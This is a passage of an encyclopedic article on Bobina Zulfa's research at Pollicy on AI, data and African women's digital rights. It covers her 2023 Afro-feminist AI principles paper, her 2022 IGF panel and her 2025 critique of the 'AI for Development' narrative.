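# Bobina Zulfa: career and work on AI, data and African women's digital rights

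## Career and work at Pollicy

Bobina Zulfa researches data, artificial intelligence (AI) and digital rights in Africa, especially how automated systems affect African women. Most of her documented work comes from Pollicy, a feminist civic-technology organisation in Kampala, Uganda. Civic technology uses data and digital tools to improve dealings between citizens and governments. Zulfa's main publication is a 2023 paper on Afro-feminist principles for AI and data, written with Amber Sinha, a researcher from India. She has also spoken on AI governance at international forums, and in 2025 she published a critique of the idea that AI will bring development to Africa.

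Digital rights are human rights, such as privacy, free expression and equal treatment, as they apply to data, the internet and automated systems. Pollicy's *Strategic Plan 2024* (2025) describes an example. At a roundtable held alongside DataFest Africa, Pollicy's yearly conference, a woman who finds work through a digital platform told an audience including parliamentarians that her boss was an algorithm, which never slept, listened or gave its reasons. Her complaint is in most respects an ordinary one about working conditions, but it is also a question of digital rights because software makes the decisions and she has nobody to appeal to.

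Afro-feminism is feminist theory built from the varied realities of African women. In *Principles of Afro-feminist AI Data*, Sinha and Zulfa (2023) start from the Ugandan scholar Sylvia Tamale's account of it in her book *Decolonization and Afro-feminism*. They read Tamale as arguing that African women need their own theories to challenge the domination they face through patriarchy, race, sexuality and global imperialism. Much Western feminism, they write, concentrates on deconstruction, or exposing how an oppressive order passes itself off as reality. Afro-feminism adds reconstruction, in which African women reclaim their dignity and self-determination, and Western knowledge and culture are no longer central. This contrast is broad, since many Western feminists have also campaigned for new laws and institutions, but it explains why the 2023 paper has a part on solutions as well as one on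 problems.

Pollicy defines Afro-feminism as an African-centred framework that recognises the diversity of African women's lives and seeks to end oppression "through the equal distribution of power". This is close to Tamale's definition, which, as Sinha and Zulfa present it, focuses more on who gets to make theory.

### Pollicy and its earlier research on AI

Pollicy, whose name combines "opinion polling" and "policymaking", started with a narrower purpose than it has now. It says its original mandate, from 2016, was to redesign public services for citizens. Its first projects dealt with open data and data literacy. In 2018 it launched Data Club and Data Ladies, two programmes where people interested in data could learn and meet others in the field. In 2019 it tripled its staff to more than 15 and ran the first DataFest. It also set up a fellowship that took in about three people a year and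 kept many of them on afterwards. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international internet rights network, says Pollicy has its headquarters in Kampala and remote staff across Africa.

Pollicy's language became more political over the following years. In its latest account of itself, Pollicy (2026) calls data and technology "tools for people, not power" and describes a move from teaching data literacy towards influencing how institutions govern and use data. Its plan for 2024–2027 has two outward-looking priorities. One is a safer internet for women and marginalised groups, which includes work against online gender-based violence and teaching people about data ownership and consent. The other is technical help and training for African governments, so that public data systems take account of gender and inequality.

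Besides research, Pollicy's staff have produced a card game about data privacy, an interactive story that teaches players to handle online threats, and another in which players take the part of East African characters and learn how misinformation spreads. At DataFest 2024 they opened an Afrofeminist Data Museum, an exhibition on African women's part in the history of data and technology. These projects aim to reach people who will never read a policy report. Pollicy's theory is that research, combined with movement building, will give women and marginalised groups more control over digital technology, and that the technology will then come to reflect their needs. The platform worker's testimony illustrates the first part of this theory, but the second is much harder to demonstrate because many other pressures act on companies and legislators.

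In its own history, Pollicy criticises large foreign technology companies for dominating African markets and taking advantage of weak regulation. It also lists Facebook among the funders and partners that helped it grow, along with Mozilla, the Dutch development organisation Hivos, the German development agency GIZ and the Omidyar Network. Pollicy therefore makes its criticism from inside a field where technology companies and their critics often work together, though this does not refute the criticism.

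Pollicy began working on AI before Zulfa's project started. In 2021 Sandra Nabulega led a team that set out to study how AI affects African women. According to Pollicy's *African Women in AI*, the team was motivated by the lack of data on the subject. There were, however, numerous examples of unintended discrimination against women where institutions already used AI. The work grew into a series of three papers, published in 2021 and 2022, on the state of AI in Africa, women as users of AI and women as its builders.

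Pollicy's *Encoded Biases* (2022), a paper from that series, starts from inequalities that are older than AI. African women have had less access than men to income, education, health care and the internet. The paper cites a 2019 estimate by GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, that 250 million more men than women use the internet, and research by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) on the shortage of women in technology jobs. These findings give some reason to expect that AI will serve African women badly, because people who are offline leave little training data and people outside the industry have little say in what it builds. But the findings concern access and employment, and don't measure the harm done by any particular AI system.

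The series lists colleagues of Zulfa, but not Zulfa herself, as authors. Her own project follows from this line of work. When she presented it in 2022, she said that Pollicy's research on gender and AI had revealed gaps that called for a separate framework.

### Zulfa's roles since 2022

Zulfa was at Pollicy by the 2022 Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the United Nations' annual meeting on internet policy, held that year in Addis Ababa. She sat on a panel about Afro-feminist AI governance and introduced herself as a data and digital rights researcher. The transcript, IGF's *Afro-feminist AI Governance* (2022), comes from live captions, which the IGF warns are not an authoritative record, and has "policy" for "Pollicy" throughout. There is little doubt that Zulfa meant Pollicy, because the moderator, Irene Mwendwa, introduced herself as working for the same organisation and called it a feminist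 think tank based in Uganda.

The framework was unfinished at that point. Zulfa told the audience that she had been working on it with a number of partners and that the session was a way to collect more views. The work led to the 2023 paper, published under the project name Visions of Afro-feminist Emancipatory, Liberatory AI (VELAI). In its footnotes, Sinha and Zulfa record consulting one source on 19 December 2022 and others as late as 11 July 2023, so work on the text continued for at least half a year after the panel.

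Zulfa shares the paper's research and writing credit with Sinha, and the credit for conceiving the project with Favour Borokini. She is the only person credited with both. Neema Iyer, Pollicy's founder, reviewed the text. The credits do not specify which parts Zulfa and Sinha each wrote, so no single argument should be attributed to Zulfa alone.

AI4D, a research programme on AI for development, lists the same work under Zulfa and Borokini (2023) and omits Sinha. The paper's own credits, which list conception and writing separately, are more reliable. AI4D seems to have mistaken the two people who conceived the project for the paper's authors. This is the only Pollicy report known to credit Zulfa as an author.

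Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, also lists Zulfa in its AI Intersections Database, a directory of people and organisations whose work connects AI with social justice. The entry gives her the same title as in 2022, Data and Digital Rights Researcher at Pollicy, and classes her work under gender justice, racial justice and human rights. It describes her subject as an Afro-feminist approach to AI governance and how AI could be "emancipatory and liberatory" for African women. The entry is undated, but both adjectives are also in VELAI's full name, so it probably dates from that project or later. The listing is a sign of recognition outside Uganda, although Mozilla is a partner of Pollicy and Iyer has held a Mozilla fellowship.

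In September 2025 Zulfa spoke at the Forum on Internet Freedom in Africa, in Windhoek, Namibia. GenderIT.org, a feminist site on internet policy, then published an article based on her remarks, which APC listed under her name on 10 November. In the article, which is as much about development policy as about data, she questions the view that AI will deliver development in Africa. In its opening, which APC republished, she writes that she has researched technology policy across the continent from an Afro-feminist perspective "for years". By then her stated interests included technology policy, international development, and culture and society, from a feminist and decolonial point of view, a wider field than her title at Pollicy suggested.

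The public record does not establish where Zulfa studied, how she came to the field, whether she has held a fellowship, when she joined Pollicy or what post she holds now.

### The people she has worked with

Favour Borokini was already working on digital rights for Pollicy when VELAI took shape. In July 2022, Siba Yahaya, Borokini, Iyer and three colleagues published *What is An Ideal Internet?*, a study of digital rights trends around the world. Pollicy produced it with Internews, a non-profit that supports independent media, and with funding from the United States Agency for International Development. Borokini and Iyer had therefore written together before the 2023 paper, on a subject close to Zulfa's own.

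Amber Sinha brought experience in law and regulation. At the IGF, Sinha described working across law, technology and society, and having been executive director of the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, until earlier that year. Sinha also held a senior fellowship on trustworthy AI and was director of research at what the captions call the "Policy Data Institute". Judging by how the captions render Pollicy's name elsewhere, this is almost certainly a Pollicy institute, which would make Sinha a colleague of Zulfa's as well as a co-writer. On the panel, Sinha warned that giving people property rights in their data could simply make the data easier to trade.

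Neema Iyer, an artist and technologist, reviewed the paper. She has been a fellow at Stanford University's Digital Civil Society Lab and serves on an advisory board on women's safety at Meta. She brought long experience of the subject to the review, but because she founded Pollicy, which published the paper, it was an internal check rather than independent peer review.

Irene Mwendwa has no credit in the paper. Her documented connection with Zulfa is the 2022 panel, which she moderated and where she asked Zulfa to explain the framework before the questions began. Mwendwa told the audience that she led initiatives at Pollicy. Open Government Partnership's undated profile, *Irene Mwendwa*, lists her as Pollicy's executive director and describes her legal background and her work on digital inclusion, elections and technology policy. Iyer had previously held that position, and by the forum's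 2025 meeting IGF (2025) listed her as founder and advisor.

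## The 2023 paper on Afro-feminist principles for AI and data

*Principles of Afro-feminist AI Data* is a background policy paper of about two dozen pages. Sinha and Zulfa wrote it for internet and technology policymakers in Africa, with the stated aim of correcting the exclusion of African women from discussion of AI. They argue from existing research and eight short case studies, and collected no new data. Their 55 footnotes cite journal articles and human rights reports, but also news stories, a TED talk and the Netflix page of a documentary, so some claims are much better supported than others.

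The paper's diagnosis and remedies both rest on the claim that the people who build and buy AI systems have the power to decide whose data to use and on what terms, and that African women are seldom among them.

### Missing data, datafication and consent

African women barely appear in the datasets that developers use to train AI. Developers usually cite the cost of collecting such data, but Sinha and Zulfa answer that choosing whom to leave out is an exercise of power. How much the gap matters depends on the use. A medical model trained on poor data, for example, could endanger a patient's life. Language also widens the gap. By their figures, natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, covers only about 1% of the world's languages, and 58.8% of adult women in sub-Saharan Africa could read in 2019.

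Collecting more data can help. The paper describes a census of Black people in Germany that gave them evidence of discrimination others had long dismissed as a myth. But Sinha and Zulfa also warn against datafication, which means turning previously unrecorded parts of life into data that companies and governments can track and use for prediction. Their example is "femtech", apps that follow menstruation, pregnancy and fertility. Many of these apps pass sensitive records to other companies for advertising, under unclear or deceptive consent terms. Removing names doesn't solve the problem, because a company can still use the pooled records to sort women into profiles and treat them accordingly.

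Asking for more data on African women is in tension with objecting to its collection. The tension eases if what matters is who controls the data and who benefits from it, which is why so much of the paper is about consent.

Data protection law relies heavily on consent, which in theory is an agreement between free and equal parties. Sinha and Zulfa borrow from feminist analyses of sexual violence, in which a "yes" means little if one side has power over the other. They find the same weakness in online contracts. Users can't negotiate the terms and often can't understand them. Requests come so often that people stop reading, and anyone who refuses may lose the service. Africans who make videos for YouTube or TikTok, for instance, must accept whatever rate the platform sets, which is much lower than in richer regions. The one-sided contract may not be the only cause of the low rate, since advertisers,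 as Sinha pointed out at the IGF in 2022, take more interest in the data of better-off people.

The paper's most serious case on consent is Uganda's digital identity card, known locally as Ndaga Muntu. Such systems link fingerprints, iris scans or other biometrics to a unique number. Ugandans need the card to get health care, welfare payments and passports, and to register a SIM card. Sinha and Zulfa rely on *Chased Away and Left to Die*, a 2021 human rights report, which found that a large share of eligible adults had no card. Most of them lived in the countryside, where registering meant a long journey and costs that many could not afford. Women were less likely than men to have the card because fewer of them knew how to register and fewer had the required documents. Requiring the card therefore did the most harm to people who had the least money and the greatest need of public services.

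Sinha and Zulfa describe all this as an absence of consent. That is right for people who registered only because they would otherwise have lost their health care. It fits less well for people who wanted the card but were excluded by the fee or the distance, which fairer terms of consent would not have changed. The case also doesn't depend on AI, because a plain database with a strict rule would have shut out the same people.

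The remedy proposed later in the paper is for governments to start from the aim of including everyone and to match the proof they demand to the risk of the service. For a low-risk service, showing one's age range might be enough, with full identification kept for higher-risk services. This would protect privacy, and it would also help people without identity cards if clinics and welfare offices accepted some other proof.

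### Data colonialism and hidden labour

Data colonialism is the claim that when foreign companies extract data from poorer regions, they repeat colonial patterns of power and gain. Sinha and Zulfa apply it to the large technology companies, which hold the data and computing power behind much of the AI that Africans use and so collect most of the profit. They extend the idea to physical extraction, as in the Katanga region of the Democratic Republic of Congo, where women and teenage boys dig cobalt for batteries without protective equipment for a dollar or two a day. They also apply it to taxation. Kenya began taxing digital services at 1.5% of sales in January 2021 and hoped to raise up to 13.9 billion shillings over three years, but in 2023 the International Monetary Fund backed a global minimum tax that would have required Kenya to give up the levy.

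These imbalances are real, but they work in different ways, and neither the mines nor the tax dispute involves extracting data. The colonial explanation also leaves out the role of African institutions. Uganda's own government runs the identity system, and Sinha and Zulfa write that African start-ups and governments hold the same kind of power over people's data as foreign companies do.

The best evidence in this part of the paper concerns labour. Perrigo's (2023) investigation for TIME, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, described how OpenAI made ChatGPT less offensive. OpenAI had trained its earlier model, GPT-3, on text from across the internet, and the model sometimes produced violent, sexist or racist remarks. To train a second system to detect such language, OpenAI needed examples labelled by people. From November 2021 it sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama,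 an outsourcing firm with staff in Kenya. About three dozen workers, in three teams, read and labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50. Employees told Perrigo that they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, and all four he interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally. Sama disputed much of this. It said that workers labeled 70 passages a shift and earned $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, that the $12.50 also covered its other costs, and that licensed therapists were available at any time. Even Sama's lowest pay figure is below the $1.52 minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi at the time. The central facts are well supported, because Perrigo had also seen payslips and hundreds of pages of internal documents, and OpenAI confirmed that Sama's workers had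 contributed to the tool.

Sinha and Zulfa give the pay as about $1.32, which is correct for the most junior workers, who were the majority. They also write that most people who do this kind of work are African, and that OpenAI took advantage of the lack of regulation in Africa. Both claims go further than Perrigo's investigation, which covered one project at one firm and did not establish why OpenAI chose it. Sinha and Zulfa ask whether such conditions should be legal, and what happened next complicates that question. Sama cancelled the contracts eight months early. Most of the workers moved to jobs without their monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit content, and others lost their jobs. One worker recalled telling managers that the work was "a way to provide for our families". Better pay and proper counselling would have been better for these workers than losing the contracts.

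Sinha and Zulfa also write that the discovery of this hidden workforce has debunked the claim that AI systems are becoming ever more intelligent, which they call a falsehood. The labels show that ChatGPT depended on human work its users never saw, but they are no evidence about whether AI's abilities are growing, since a system can depend on human labour and still improve quickly.

AI has improved very quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the latest measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and the horizon was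 doubling about every 3.6 months. The trend is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, although a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

These are mostly software tasks with answers that a computer can check. Models did worse where the work required judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some scepticism about what AI can do is still reasonable, but the paper's general denial was wrong, and its complaint about the Kenyan workers doesn't depend on that denial.

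### Techno-chauvinism and privacy

The denial was part of an attack on exaggerated marketing, which Sinha and Zulfa make much better under the heading of techno-chauvinism, the belief that a technological solution is always the best one. They cite the American writer Meredith Broussard on this belief. They accept that AI could improve health care, farming and education, but they object that people in Africa tend to greet any new technology as progress, even when it does serious harm. They point to plans for smart cities, which governments promote without much discussion of what life in such a heavily recorded place would be like.

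Uganda's identity card would have been a good example, although the paper doesn't use it as one. Governments adopt these systems because they expect efficiency, security and less fraud. A government that looks only at the technology can easily miss the administrative question of whether the poorest citizens can reach a registration office.

The last part of the diagnosis concerns what Sinha and Zulfa call a spatial understanding of privacy, in which people have privacy at home and give it up when they go out in public. Applied to the internet, this view implies that a woman who posts a photograph or an opinion has no grounds to object to what strangers do with it. The same reasoning excuses catcalling in the street. Sinha and Zulfa argue instead that a person has a right to privacy wherever she goes. Their case study is African women journalists, who use online spaces to reach readers and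 protect one another. They face stalking, threats and the publication of their private details there, and many censor themselves in response.

The argument is convincing for stalking and exposed addresses, but less so for insults and body shaming, which the paper also counts as direct violations of privacy. Such comments are abusive whether or not they reveal anything private, and a regulator would probably need a different law to deal with them.

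### The remedies

Sinha and Zulfa first ask policymakers and developers to work with the people who suffer harm to decide what counts as harm. They base this on intersectionality, the idea that disadvantages such as those of race, sex, class and language combine and must be examined together. A designer who assumes a universal user will miss these combinations.

Sinha and Zulfa illustrate the method with platform work, in five steps. Policymakers first seek out the workers directly, through several channels. The two sides then hold a dialogue and learn from each other. This dialogue produces recurring themes and a set of categories for the workers' overlapping identities. Policymakers use both to decide where the harm lies. Finally, they either put one theme at the centre or treat all of them as equally important, depending on the issue. Sinha and Zulfa add that the process is repetitive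 and needs enough time.

This would probably reveal harms that officials in the capital would not think of, but it includes no rule for resolving disagreements. If some drivers want longer hours and others want protection from night work, policymakers would have to choose between them at the fifth step. The five steps do not involve the platform, so someone would still have to turn the findings into obligations for it.

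The main instrument for that is the algorithmic impact assessment, a structured review of whom an automated system may help or harm. Sinha and Zulfa want governments to carry one out before a system goes into use, again afterwards and then at intervals, with feminist principles among the measures. A government would announce what it plans to deploy, collect responses from the public and from experts in civil society, universities and the media, weigh the benefits against the burdens, and then adopt or reject the system. The assessment has to count burdens group by group rather than as a single total, because a digital identity card might benefit most Ugandans and still cut off rural women from clinics. The work on defining harm would help with this count.

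Sinha and Zulfa concede that most governments, in Africa and elsewhere, lack the capacity to carry out these assessments, and that institutional support is hard to obtain. They propose setting up commissions of different interest groups and a new standards body, but a state that can't staff an assessment will also struggle to staff a commission. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa*, which draws on a March 2026 workshop with officials from 12 countries, confirms that technical capacity to assess AI risks remains limited. It recommends nearly the opposite approach, because enforcing existing laws better may achieve more than creating institutions where capacity is short. Tech Labari's *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (2025) counts 35 African countries with data protection laws, though few have regulators able to audit an algorithm. Training those regulators seems the more realistic start.

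On accountability, Sinha and Zulfa argue that because an algorithm is not a legal person, the law must hold the organisations that build or use it liable. They want human oversight wherever a system could seriously affect someone's life, as in health care or crime prediction. They also want organisations to disclose every likely use of people's data, including sale and surveillance. They accept that full transparency isn't possible, since even developers can't fully explain some models, and they mention reliability, meaning very few errors, as a substitute.

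Reliability is a weak substitute in their own example of loan scoring, where applicants can't learn how the system reached a score or appeal against it. A low average error rate doesn't help a woman whose score is wrong, and errors may well be more common among people left out of the training data. Sinha offered a better standard at the IGF, which was that a system should be transparent enough for users to form a working idea of it.

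Much of this is reform, and Sinha and Zulfa agree with the American feminist bell hooks that reforms alone enlarge existing structures without challenging them. To change the structure, they propose communal data governance based on Ubuntu, an African ethic that they render as "I am because you are" and that stresses a person's duties to the community. People would collectively keep ultimate ownership of their data and know how others use it. One form of this governance is the data trust, in which trustees manage data on behalf of the people it describes. They also like the semi-commons, which would share the value of data widely while avoiding the waste that they see as a risk of full communal ownership.

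The reasoning behind this is sound up to a point, since one user can't bargain with a global platform but an organised group perhaps can. But communities have their own inequalities, and readers might expect a feminist paper to discuss them more. If a village trust agreed to share women's reproductive health records with a research company and one woman objected, an ethic of duty to the community could easily count against her.

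Sinha had addressed this problem at the IGF, before the paper came out. Sinha suggested treating data as a matter of autonomy, because data come from people's bodies and affect their choices. Both individuals and groups could exercise this autonomy, and Sinha favoured collectives that represent shared identities and can stand up to powerful companies. Where the two conflict, Sinha would "privilege individual choice and individual autonomy" over the collective interest, so the woman in the village could withhold her records. The published paper contains no such rule and criticises data protection law for being individualistic. It would be stronger with the rule, particularly as another panellist, Kristophina Shilongo, described a Namibian conservation scheme that invoked Ubuntu but ended up benefiting only men.

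### African AI policy since 2023

The policy landscape in the paper is now out of date. Sinha and Zulfa wrote that very few African countries had a concrete national AI strategy. This was fair at the time, as the OECD dates only those of Mauritius, Egypt, Rwanda and Tunisia to 2022 or earlier. By April 2026 the OECD listed 17 African countries with a strategy. That figure is approximate, because Zimbabwe appears twice and Lesotho is listed both as having a strategy and as still preparing one. The list also dates Ghana's strategy to 2023, whereas Just Security's *Africa's AI Strategies Cannot Say No* reports that the cabinet approved it in February 2026. The number is still rising. *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Gabon was finalising its strategy at the end of November. Even so, more than two thirds of African countries have none.

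The paper describes the African Union's work on AI as at an early stage. The Union adopted a continental strategy in July 2024. According to the entry *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) in the OECD's policy database, the strategy recommends impact assessments. This part of the paper's programme therefore now has official backing, but it does not yet have the staff to carry it out.

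The criticism of the strategies' content is less dated. Sinha and Zulfa complained that Egypt and Mauritius treated AI as a route to productivity and paid little attention to its social effects. Three years later, Just Security makes much the same complaint about the newer strategies, finding that all of them are organised around "development" and are weak at protecting people. The OECD reports that African languages also remain badly underrepresented in commercial AI. Masakhane, a research community that works across the continent, has nonetheless built open tests for more than 100 of them.

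African governments have taken up a version of the data colonialism argument. Draft policies released by Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya since January 2025 describe dependence on American technology companies as a threat to security and sovereignty, according to the news site iAfrica. South Africa took the same view in a draft it withdrew in April 2026, after the AI tools used to write it had invented citations. Such sovereignty would move control of data from foreign companies to African states. That may change very little for a Ugandan woman without an identity card, because her own government made the card compulsory.

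## Talks and articles on AI in Africa since 2022

### The 2022 panel in Addis Ababa

At the 2022 IGF, Zulfa invited comments on the draft VELAI framework. Many AI principles already existed, so she first had to explain why Africa needed more. She argued that a framework that claims to be global should represent different groups of people, and that the existing ones left out the views of African women.

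Zulfa based much of her argument on intersectionality because, in her view, there is no universal user. According to the IGF transcript, she said that barely any African languages were included in the models then being developed. She also objected that the industry's pace leaves little time to find out what different users need.

Kristophina Shilongo, a Namibian researcher at the policy institute Research ICT Africa, gave the example of a chatbot for victims of domestic violence in southern Africa. Using it could put women in more danger, because many of them live with their abusers and share a phone with them. Adding more languages wouldn't solve that. Shilongo also described systems that track wildlife by its footprints. They collect no personal data, but they can reveal where San communities are, because the San move with the animals. A designer who didn't know how these people live would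 miss both dangers.

When the moderator asked about techno-chauvinism, Zulfa made much the same argument that later appeared in the 2023 paper: AI has real potential for African women, but people shouldn't assume that every imported technology is progress. She mentioned anti-poverty programmes whose monitoring of villages becomes surveillance, and biometric identity systems that keep people from public services. The paper documented the identity systems, but Zulfa named no particular poverty programme, so that claim is hard to check. It is plausible, because showing that a programme reduces poverty requires measuring poor households repeatedly.

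Shilongo also asked what governments give up when they invest in AI. She had lived through eight-hour power cuts in South Africa and doubted that policymakers should let AI distract them from the electricity supply.

Bridget Boakye, who led work on AI at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, was more optimistic. Boakye argued that officials can't oversee a technology they don't understand, so outsiders should train them and help them test and adopt it responsibly. The institute had surveyed opinion in countries including Nigeria, South Africa, Egypt and Kenya. People there accepted various uses of AI more readily than people in richer countries did, and hoped for fairer distribution of welfare, better health and better farming. Boakye wanted governments to build on this trust without overselling the technology.

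The survey is a good reason to take African demand for AI seriously, but it measured hopes and can't show that AI has delivered any of these things. Yolanda Lannquist, whose organisation, The Future Society, led the drafting of national AI strategies for Rwanda, Ghana and Tunisia, saw a danger in the same enthusiasm. She said that countries in the Global South often expect AI to help in schools or on farms before anyone has done enough testing. Her view is useful support for Zulfa's warning because she helps governments adopt AI.

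On trust, Zulfa herself called for accountability. She said that developers and the governments that buy or build AI systems should all be answerable, and that someone must be able to put the harm right when it occurs. Accountability matters more because many models are black boxes, meaning outsiders can't see how they reach a result.

Boakye offered some evidence that accountability was improving. Between early 2020 and the start of 2022, the number of African countries with data protection laws rose from about 28 to 33, and the number of authorities to enforce them rose from about 15 to 18. Women held about 45% of data protection commissioner posts, and Boakye linked their leadership to the greater activity. The figures don't establish that link, because governments might have passed the laws anyway. On these figures, about 15 countries also had a law but no regulator, the sort of gap Zulfa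 was worried about.

### Objections from the floor

A man based in Johannesburg liked the panel but thought its approach risked "self-marginalising", because others would settle the big questions without Afro-feminists if they concentrated on the margins. He gave the example of internet fragmentation, the splitting of the internet into separate national or regional networks. He also brought up Zimbabwe's agreement with CloudWalk, a Chinese facial recognition company. People had argued over whether the project was for mass surveillance or for training CloudWalk's software on African faces, and whether the government or the company owned the data. He asked what an Afro-feminist would say about these issues, and how the panel used American writing on race and gender in places with a different history.

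Shilongo replied instead of Zulfa. She said that people use this kind of question as a weapon against Africans, and that Afro-feminism has never existed apart from feminist thought in America and elsewhere. Her reply addressed the American literature and, in part, the fear of isolation, but nobody took up fragmentation or CloudWalk. This was a missed opportunity, because the Zimbabwean case involves nearly everything Zulfa had been talking about, including an imported technology, a foreign company and people with no say over their data. Zulfa's example of identity systems also suggests an answer to the charge of self-marginalisation, because the people these systems shut out are often the first to face the big question of how much power a state should have over its citizens.

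A speaker from India objected that the discussion had little substance until Africans were represented in the data, and that explaining how AI systems work would mean little until Africa and the rest of the Global South had enough AI engineers. The speaker did not ask for a reply, and the panel gave none. Zulfa would presumably have agreed about the data, since she had complained about missing languages. It is less clear that including Africans in the data and having enough engineers must come first. Training engineers takes years, and a woman turned away from a clinic because of a biometric system needs someone to appeal to now. Collecting data before there are rules on consent would also make the rules harder to apply later.

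Zulfa answered two questions. One was about how colonialism persists in AI policy and what people can do about it. She said the framework calls the extraction of African data neocolonialism. As a remedy she proposed, in rather general terms, new ways of thinking about how people collect and analyse data and develop AI, guided by Afro-feminism.

The other question was how policymakers could use the work of Sylvia Tamale and other African feminist scholars. Zulfa replied that there isn't much work on Afro-feminism, so what exists is a blueprint for nearly everything she and her partners do. Her answer explained how Tamale's theory influences researchers, but not how policymakers could use it. Shilongo came closer to answering by pointing to the section on data justice in the African Union's data policy framework.

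A Brazilian participant asked how to persuade officials unused to human rights arguments. Amber Sinha suggested talking about efficiency instead, and showing officials that systems designed for Western conditions often don't work elsewhere. This is probably the most practical advice anyone gave that day, but it fails when a harmful system works well. An accurate facial recognition network, for example, is efficient, which makes it more attractive to a government that wants to watch its critics.

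### The African Union's strategy and Pollicy's response

The African Union's Executive Council adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* at a session in Accra on 18–19 July 2024. In it, the Union argues that AI can create jobs, improve public services and help with farming, education and health. To get these benefits, African countries need reliable electricity, broadband, computing power, good data and trained people. The Union therefore combines adoption, investment and regulation in one programme of fifteen action areas.

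In the document, the Union acknowledges that AI may discriminate against women, displace workers and harm indigenous knowledge. It also accepts that developers usually take their data from richer countries and that development teams lack diversity, which is close to what Zulfa said in Addis Ababa. It asks its Commission to support African-led research on the risks. There is a reasonable argument for this approach, which is that foreign AI will reach Africa whatever governments do, and that countries with their own data, skills and rules will be better able to bargain over it.

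The African Union calls on member states to declare AI a national priority and to raise domestic money for it. Turobov (2025), who analysed 99 African Union policy documents and public statements from 2017 to 2024, concluded that the Union was promoting an African approach to AI before the material conditions existed to sustain it. Nearly 600 million people have no electricity. Supporters can answer that the strategy includes electricity among the things to build. The dispute is about whether an AI programme would bring power to those people sooner or use up money that could have connected them.

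Pollicy's reaction was mixed. Its web post *Beyond the good and bad* noted the praise for the strategy as timely and as a way for Africa to join the global discussion and plan for both benefits and protection. The post has no named author, so it can't be taken as Zulfa's view.

Pollicy was much more critical of how the Union had consulted people. It wrote an open letter to African heads of state with the Media Institute of Southern Africa and Shilongo, and close to 45 organisations and individuals signed it. The Union had held its online consultations on 19–24 April 2024, allowing six days to discuss four very broad themes. The three asked for full participation before heads of state adopted the strategy, but they submitted the letter on 22 July, three days after the Executive Council's session had ended. They later wrote that they had received no response, and that some signatories had asked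 them for a copy of the adopted text. Zulfa is not among the named authors. The rushed consultation weakens the Union's description of its approach as people-centric and inclusive, though it doesn't make the policy wrong.

### "Another false dawn for Africa?"

Zulfa's next documented contribution was her talk at the Windhoek forum of 24–26 September 2025. CIPESA, an African internet policy organisation, hosted the forum, according to Research ICT Africa's *Shaping Internet Freedom in Africa* (2025). Others at the forum had similar doubts about AI. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on Internet Governance, Platform Accountability, and AI at FIFAfrica 2025* describes discussions of how data centres and other projects might not last without basic connectivity and digital literacy. Participants also treated the lack of large language models in indigenous African languages as a sign of a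 deeper exclusion.

Zulfa also questioned the story that justifies such projects. In "Another false dawn for Africa? Deconstructing the AI for Development narrative", an article based on the talk, she writes that discussion of an issue produces stories that people use, often without noticing, to explain events and decide what to do. She argues that over the past few years African policymakers have come to generally agree on one such story, that AI will "somehow" lead to development, which she calls AI for Development, or AI4D. According to the article, which APC republished in part, the narrative's promoters include governments, regional bodies, foreign and international development agencies, civil society, grassroots movements and the technology sector.

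She then argues that unequal power has shaped Africa's place in the global AI industry, and that this limits how far AI can transform the continent. She therefore says policymakers should rethink what AI4D means, starting with Africa's connected crises and their structural causes, and then asking what AI could realistically do about them. Zulfa is "apprehensive" about whether AI will help to build an inclusive society but, as in 2022, she doesn't reject it.

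There is good evidence that the narrative exists. The African Union's strategy is subtitled "Harnessing AI for Africa's Development and Prosperity". Yilma and Wodajo find in *Strategy as Governance* that recent African policies put considerable emphasis on AI's opportunities, which fits Just Security's complaint about the newer strategies. But there is less agreement on the narrative than Zulfa suggests. The University of Cape Town's *Artificial Intelligence and Development in Africa* (2024) had already discussed Yousif Hassan's critique of AI4D, and Africa Is Country's *The stories shaping Africa’s AI future* (2026) describes several competing accounts, from "leapfrogging" older stages of development to a new economy of extraction.

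Zulfa deserves credit for including her own field, civil society, among the promoters. But the breadth of her list makes it a weaker explanation. A charity and a cloud computing company may both talk about development but want quite different things, and a critic needs to know which of them is shaping a policy.

The title implies that Africa has seen such promises before. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Development knowledge politics and imagining the future of AI in Africa* traces the idea to the American president Harry Truman, who held that poorer countries needed more production and that modern science and technology would provide it. According to the paper, Truman's view reduced very different societies to a single condition, "underdevelopment", and hid how much of the West's wealth came from plunder. This history is a reason for caution, but whether AI will disappoint depends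 on what particular systems do.

Some AI4D projects help test Zulfa's argument about power. Bot Populi's *AI is Africa’s new development mantra but can it fix development* mentions FarmSpeak Technology in Nigeria, one of several projects that apply machine learning to farming, for example to predict crop diseases. It also describes MERIAM, in which the charity Action Against Hunger and its partners monitor and predict drought to anticipate malnutrition. A farmer who gets an accurate and affordable warning of disease may save the crop even if a foreign company owns the model, but a forecast of malnutrition helps only if a government or an aid agency has food and decides to send it. Zulfa's argument is therefore stronger for projects like MERIAM, where the benefit depends on institutions with money and power, than for tools people can use themselves.

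The article is Zulfa's latest known publication, and there is no public record of a later talk or interview.

### Okolo's critique and the remaining disagreements

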